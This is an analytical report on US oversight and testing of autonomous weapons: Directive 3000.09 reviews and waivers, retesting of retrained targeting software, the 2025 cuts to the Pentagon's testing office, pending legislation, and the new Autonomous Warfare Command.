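CSIS has called the senior review "incredibly rigorous", but the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review is a real obstacle or a formality without knowing how many weapons the officials have approved, refused or sent back for more tests.

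### Exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt.

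A ship's automatic gun fits the first of these, and the Patriot in automatic mode presumably does too when it defends a base. The exemption makes sense because a missile can arrive before anyone has time to choose a target by hand. However, the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was defending itself against what its computer had misidentified as such a missile. An exempt programme must still run the tests, and it must document why it is exempt before formal development and again before fielding.

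In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver doesn't cancel the duty to test, which is in another part of the directive. But in the review, officials outside the service must confirm that the tests were done. If the Deputy Secretary waived it for the tank-hunting drone, and the drone was not on the oversight list, there could be nobody outside the Army checking the Army's testing.

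Congress addressed these waivers in a section of the fiscal 2026 defence act titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The section amended part of the previous year's act to add provisions on legal reviews when the Pentagon approves and deploys lethal autonomous weapons. Notifying legislators lets them ask questions about a waiver, but it doesn't replace the review.

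### Testing again after a change

Suppose the Army fields the drone and retrains its recogniser six months later. Retraining could alter any part of the drone's behaviour. The directive requires "appropriate" testing, as the testing office directs, for any change after the initial operational test, to make sure critical safety features have not got worse. Engineers should automate these tests where they can.

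The directive then describes changes in terms of "operating states". The drone might have separate states for searching, tracking and attacking. If engineers add or revise a state, testers must examine how the drone behaves in it. If engineers change how the drone moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

This language suits software that engineers wrote as a set of modes and switches. A retrained drone could keep the same three states, and the same rules for moving between them, but start to mistake ambulances for tanks. Testers could reasonably call that a degraded safety feature. They could also point to a separate duty to monitor whether changes in the design or the environment call for more tests. But the clause doesn't automatically require a full retest, and it doesn't mention learning.

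Under the manual, the programme manager must decide in advance which events will trigger further testing and reporting. Testers must make it possible to detect "data drift", a gradual change in what the system's sensors or data feeds supply. They must also support safeguards such as returning to an earlier version if the current one behaves badly.

The drone must go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Moving it from desert to snow might well qualify. Monthly retraining is harder to classify. If every new model counted as a substantial change, officials would face 24 reviews a year for a single drone, so they would have a strong incentive to write the original approval broadly.

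### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. According to the memorandum, earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", while competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It told the national security agencies to speed up by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

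The memorandum also requires AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". It does not say which barriers are unnecessary or tell the Pentagon to cut any particular test. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive adopted that definition, testers of the desert drone would have to find out how it performs in snow, even if the Army had no plans to use it in snow.

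The effect on testing therefore depends on a text that the public hasn't seen. An update could remove a required test or signature. It could also keep every requirement but set shorter deadlines, or extend the rules to the targeting software that the 2023 version probably leaves out.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a version with weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He added that if an American weapon killed civilians in a host country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians there. Tests against deception become more important because the enemy would look for the input that causes the most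 political damage, even if it rarely occurs in ordinary use.

Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. He had heard nothing when NOTUS interviewed him about a week after he sent the letter. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

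That trust has some basis, since soldiers don't want weapons that might turn on them. But older test records suggest it has limits. The Army knew from operational tests that the Patriot confused aircraft with missiles, yet it went to war in 2003 without fully fixing the problem. Republican Senator Mike Rounds gave a different reason for regular updates, saying that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months.

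### What Congress may put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June, five days after the president's order. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and add criteria for testing. If the draft became law, the Pentagon could no longer abolish the review by revising its directive.

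The testing office would have to make sure that these weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This wording comes almost unchanged from the directive, where it describes a duty of the whole department and the testing office only evaluates the systems it oversees. The administration had meanwhile proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

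Weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. Investigators could use such a record to learn what the tank-hunting drone had identified its target as, even if the drone destroyed itself in the attack, as long as it transmitted the record first.

Another section would create a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most valuable part of the bill for judging the tests, because a complete record of incidents in service would begin to show how many serious faults the tests miss, a count that is now lacking. The record would depend on units reporting their own mistakes, and on someone noticing them, which is hard when a drone attacks a vehicle far from any friendly observer.

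The committee also adopted much of Senator Mark Kelly's proposal to keep people in charge of lethal force, described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the autonomous weapons sections as part of the basic text, so those sections had support from both parties. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it also repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specifies that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. In mid-June the bill had not reached the Senate floor, and the Senate would still have to agree on a final version with the House.

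### Do AI projects follow the rules?

In October 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon had not finished putting its principles for responsible AI into practice. Under the directive, the senior officials must verify before development that there are plans for an AI-enabled weapon to comply with those principles and with a 2022 plan for carrying them out. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon's use will comply with both.

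By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an account of the audit. The Pentagon had completed about 55 per cent of the tasks, against a target of 76 per cent for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. In February, the division that coordinates the work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and officials expected more trouble filling the rest. The main working-level coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

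Those figures count administrative tasks, so reaching 100 per cent would not have shown that any weapon was reliable, and a programme could test a weapon well while the Pentagon's plan was still unfinished. GAO also found that the Pentagon was counting completed tasks but had not developed measures of whether it was putting responsible AI into practice.

Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that, according to officials, the AI-enabled weapons and other projects the Pentagon is building don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. A departure from the guidelines on reliability would do the most harm in target recognition, and the senior review is supposed to catch it before the weapon reaches the troops.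 A departure from a guideline on paperwork need not make a weapon less safe.

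## Can the Pentagon's testing office still do this work?

The Pentagon's testing office can still judge big weapon programmes, but it probably has too few people to look closely at many of the autonomous weapons the services now want. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 in May 2025, and by September it had grown back to only 45. The public may also see less of its work, because in July 2026 the office took down the links to 25 years of annual reports.

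### The cuts of May 2025

In his Department of Defense memo of 27 May, Hegseth told the office to drop everything the law did not require. He cut its staff to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. The other civilians were to receive dismissal notices within seven days. The existing senior executives went on leave, and Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, took over the director's duties.

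The memo also ended contractor support within seven days. The office had relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation, for technical analysis and managing the Pentagon's raw test data. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, the institute's president told staff he had received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where its staff handle classified material.

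The table gives GAO's count of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
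| Other posts, by subtraction | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 30 | 45 |

Most of the 37 other posts were presumably in two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One handled strategy, policy and emerging technologies, and had sponsored research on testing AI. The office issued its manual on AI-enabled systems five months before the cuts, and the manual still leaves out language models and reinforcement learning. Filling those gaps will take specialists, and it isn't clear who in the office would do the work. A new technical director might take on some of it.

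New cyber and space units recovered faster than most of the office. Cyber skills are useful for testing autonomous weapons, since an enemy may try to take control of one. But staff told GAO that the office now lacks expertise in electronic warfare, according to Military Times. Jamming, a form of electronic warfare, is one of the first things an enemy would try against a drone. The land team, which would presumably oversee the Army's ground robots, has five posts, down from 19.

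The office lost seniority as well as staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equivalent to two-star generals, and that rank helped when they had to tell a service that its test plan was inadequate. Lower-ranking staff now do the deputies' work on top of their own. The current director told GAO that he was trying to turn these roles into senior supervisory posts, though still below executive rank.

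### Why the published counts differ

Published figures for the staff cut vary because they count different things. GAO's figure of 126 is the number of authorised civilian posts, of which Breaking Defense reports that 106 were filled. CBS News put the civilian staff at 118. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people in post, 82 of them civilians. The cut was therefore 76 per cent of authorised civilian posts (126 to 30), but 52 per cent when the 94 people in post are compared with the memo's total of 45 civilian and military staff. Nobody has explained the difference between 106 and 82 civilians, though the counts may come from different dates. The later figure of 45 covers only civilian posts, unlike the memo's total of 45.

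The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes at the end of fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, according to GAO. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152 by August 2025. The starting figures are compatible, because 14 programmes could have left the list before the cuts. The final figures are compatible only if the office added 21 programmes by the end of September, or if GAO counted some that POGO did not, such as classified ones. Breaking Defense gave 173 as the number before the removals, but according to GAO's yearly figures it was the number afterward.

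Not every removal weakened oversight, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. In the remaining cases, the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary, which is harder for outsiders to check. The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft lost oversight of its operational testing, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Follow Up Letter to the Department of Defense on Weapons Testing*. The aircraft is one of the Army's highest priorities and will replace or supplement some of its Black Hawk helicopters.

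Even with the shorter list, the office had about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post (173 ÷ 45), up from 2.1 before the cuts (265 ÷ 126). Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know, so these ratios understate the strain on some of them.

### Fast routes and cheap weapons

Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more programmes on the middle tier of acquisition. But by February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes were on its oversight list. The office's staff warned GAO that the services could use this and other fast routes for prototypes to avoid the operational and live fire tests that the law requires.

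The staff were describing a possibility, and GAO's summary names no service that had chosen a fast route for this reason. Services also have good reasons to choose one, since it can deliver a useful weapon years sooner. But a programme can lose independent oversight whatever the service's motive. For example, the Army's swarming air launched effects left the oversight list after the Army moved them to a route for urgent purchases.

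Cheap weapons can escape oversight even without a special route. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, explains that the office must oversee a programme if its research and development will cost more than $525 million in 2020 dollars or its procurement more than $3 billion. If the tank-hunting drone costs $50,000, the Army could buy 50,000 of them for $2.5 billion and stay below the procurement threshold. The director or the Secretary can designate a cheaper programme for oversight, as POGO points out, but a director who is short of staff has a reason not to.

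These thresholds make sense when the most expensive weapons are also the most complicated. A cheap drone that runs learned software may be harder to test than an expensive gun, and its mistakes can kill just as many people.

### A risk, but no confirmed failure

GAO found that the cuts had raised the risk of a faulty weapon reaching troops, but it did not find a case in which they had allowed this to happen. The warnings came partly from staff who had lost colleagues and gained work, which gave them some interest in stressing the danger. The lack of a confirmed case is not yet reassuring, because the audit ended only a year after the cuts and most weapons take much longer than that to get from testing to the troops. Such a case would also be hard to find, because an office that examines fewer weapons will record fewer faults.

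The office is still working. Robert Behler, who directed it during President Trump's first term, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law required, especially the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024. The office did publish its annual report for fiscal 2025. But it missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganisation had affected its testing work, and still hadn't done so by May 2026. In June it was analysing its own workload.

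GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing. It also raised the idea of a data store run by the Pentagon, so that testers would not lose access to their evidence again when a contract ended.

### The case for a smaller office

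Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions in the office, and some duplication does exist, since the services also evaluate their own trials. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* quotes a former senior defence official who thought a smaller office was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services have robust testing organisations of their own.

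The Sergeant York case partly supports that view, since the Army's own testers exposed the weapon's faults. But the Army's official position was much more favorable than their results, which is when a second opinion is most useful. The services may also be cutting their own testing. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth how his plans for the office took those reductions into account (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

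The former official added that a change in testing standards would be more worrying, but saw no sign of one in the memo. Less than seven months later, Congress excused some programmes from the usual initial operational test, which weakens that reassurance.

Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, or about 80 per cent of the roughly $377 million that the office cost. Even at $250,000 a post, removing 96 posts would save only $24 million, so most of the saving would have to come from contractors and the support programmes the office runs. Warren and Norcross asked for the analysis behind the figure and said the Pentagon had provided none. The expected saving is only 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon proposed for 2027. Weinberger expected to save ten times as much by cancelling the Sergeant York, though the testing office was only partly responsible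 for that decision.

There may also be a reason for the cuts that the memo doesn't mention. Several anonymous sources told Albon that leaders were frustrated with the office for adding Golden Dome, a $175 billion missile defence project, to its oversight list. They also described old tensions between the office and the services, so Golden Dome may have been only the last of several grievances.

### What Congress protected

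Some Republicans also had doubts, including Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. Soon after the memo, he said the cuts would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". In December 2025 Congress responded with section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The section's text appears in the notes to Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

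Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Until 30 September 2027, it also bars the Secretary from closing, merging, transferring or weakening seven of the office's programmes. These include its cyber assessments, its research on enemy threats and a programme for modernising tests. The Secretary, acting through the director, can waive this protection for a particular programme, but must first send Congress a plan and wait 30 days.

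The section makes the projected savings harder to achieve, since much of the office's spending goes on programmes like these. It does less for the teams that review individual aircraft, ships and vehicles, which are not among the seven. It also doesn't define "sufficient" funding. The administration later proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, although GAO had found that staff had more work than they could handle. Warren and Norcross argue that the Pentagon is already breaking the requirement, but GAO did not reach that conclusion.

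Another section of the same act requires the office to assess the command and control system for defending the United States against missiles. This requirement appears to cover part of Golden Dome, so Congress has prevented the office from dropping that part entirely.

### The missing reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to its annual reports from its website. Opening its current oversight list now requires a Common Access Card, the electronic pass issued to military staff, officials and some contractors. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered public facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

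That danger is plausible. An enemy might learn from a test report that a missile performs poorly in heavy rain, from a contract notice which units have it, and from a budget document that the repair is two years away. Together, these facts would help the enemy decide where and when to attack. Analysts have always been able to combine such facts by hand, but AI makes it easy to do this for hundreds of weapons.

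The argument is much stronger for future reports than for old ones. Foreign intelligence services have had years to copy the old reports, and POGO found on 17 August that anyone with a file's direct web address could still open it. The office could also remove sensitive details from a report and publish the rest, as it already does with classified findings.

POGO believes the withdrawal breaks two laws. One requires the director, if the annual report is classified or otherwise controlled, to also send Congress a version free of such restrictions. The other requires the Pentagon to post the reports it owes Congress on a public website. The second law is the more direct basis for the objection, because the first doesn't require the report to be put online. Under a 2016 law, the duty to submit the annual report was set to expire at the end of 2021. But Congress has amended the duty since then,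 and in December 2025 it referred to the report as "required", so it evidently considers the duty still in force.

POGO has put copies of the annual reports and oversight lists in a public archive. The reports come out every year, so a missing one is easy to spot. The office issues oversight lists at irregular intervals, so POGO can't be sure it has found them all.

At the end of August, Defense News reported that readers still needed an access card. The Pentagon does not appear to have restored public access by early December. An official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future annual reports would be public. The next one is due by 31 January 2027. Whether the Pentagon releases it publicly will show how far the new policy extends.

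The office had tried to limit public detail before. During the Biden administration it planned to mark its reports as controlled unclassified information, which would have kept them from the public, but it dropped the plan after a backlash. In 2022 Congress changed the law to require a version without such controls. The Army had the full report on the IVAS headset marked the same way, and in July 2026 the Pentagon used the marking to block a GAO report on the F-35. Recent annual reports from the office still contain clear negative verdicts, though the F-35's public entry left out the main findings on whether the aircraft was effective. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, was too dismissive when he told Responsible Statecraft that the annual reports had already lost most of their power to show which weapons were winners and losers.

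These annual reports provide most of the public evidence about how American uncrewed weapons perform in tests. Without new reports, outsiders would depend largely on manufacturers' announcements and on leaks after accidents.

### Who would test for the Autonomous Warfare Command?

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have some of the powers of a military service, to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", with troops, engineers and entrepreneurs adapting equipment together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He drew the idea from Ukraine, where he thought the ability to adapt had mattered more than any one type of drone.

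Much about the command is unsettled. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own branch of it. The command's start-up money depends on a spending bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. The idea has some support in Congress. Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, described a similar proposal in the Senate committee's defence bill that June.

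A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to be able to begin operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports deadlines from the memo that cover robotics careers, the choice of a commander and talks with Congress about powers to buy weapons, but none that concern testing.

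If the command bought the tank-hunting drone, the Army's test agency could test it as it would an Army programme. The agency has the ranges and the experience, but it might have to put the Army's own work first. The command could instead set up its own testers, who would work beside the drone's operators and see problems within days. But those testers would answer to the commander who had bought the drone and wanted to use it, which is the kind of arrangement Congress created the testing office to guard against.

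The testing office could supervise either group if the director put the drone on the oversight list. But approving one large test would not be enough if the command updated the drone's software every two weeks. That would produce 26 versions a year, and most would be obsolete before the office could finish a report. The alternative route Congress created in December 2025 might suit this pace better, because it gives the office raw data throughout a system's life. The office would then need people who understood learned software and had time to study the data, for this drone and for every other weapon the command was updating.

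The 2023 directive would still require realistic tests and senior approval for the drone, but it doesn't require the testers to be outside the command. Congress could add that requirement in the legislation the Pentagon wants, and the Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with legislators by 31 December 2026. If Congress passes no law, the Secretary can still delegate existing powers to the command, according to the memo, and would then presumably decide who tests the command's weapons.
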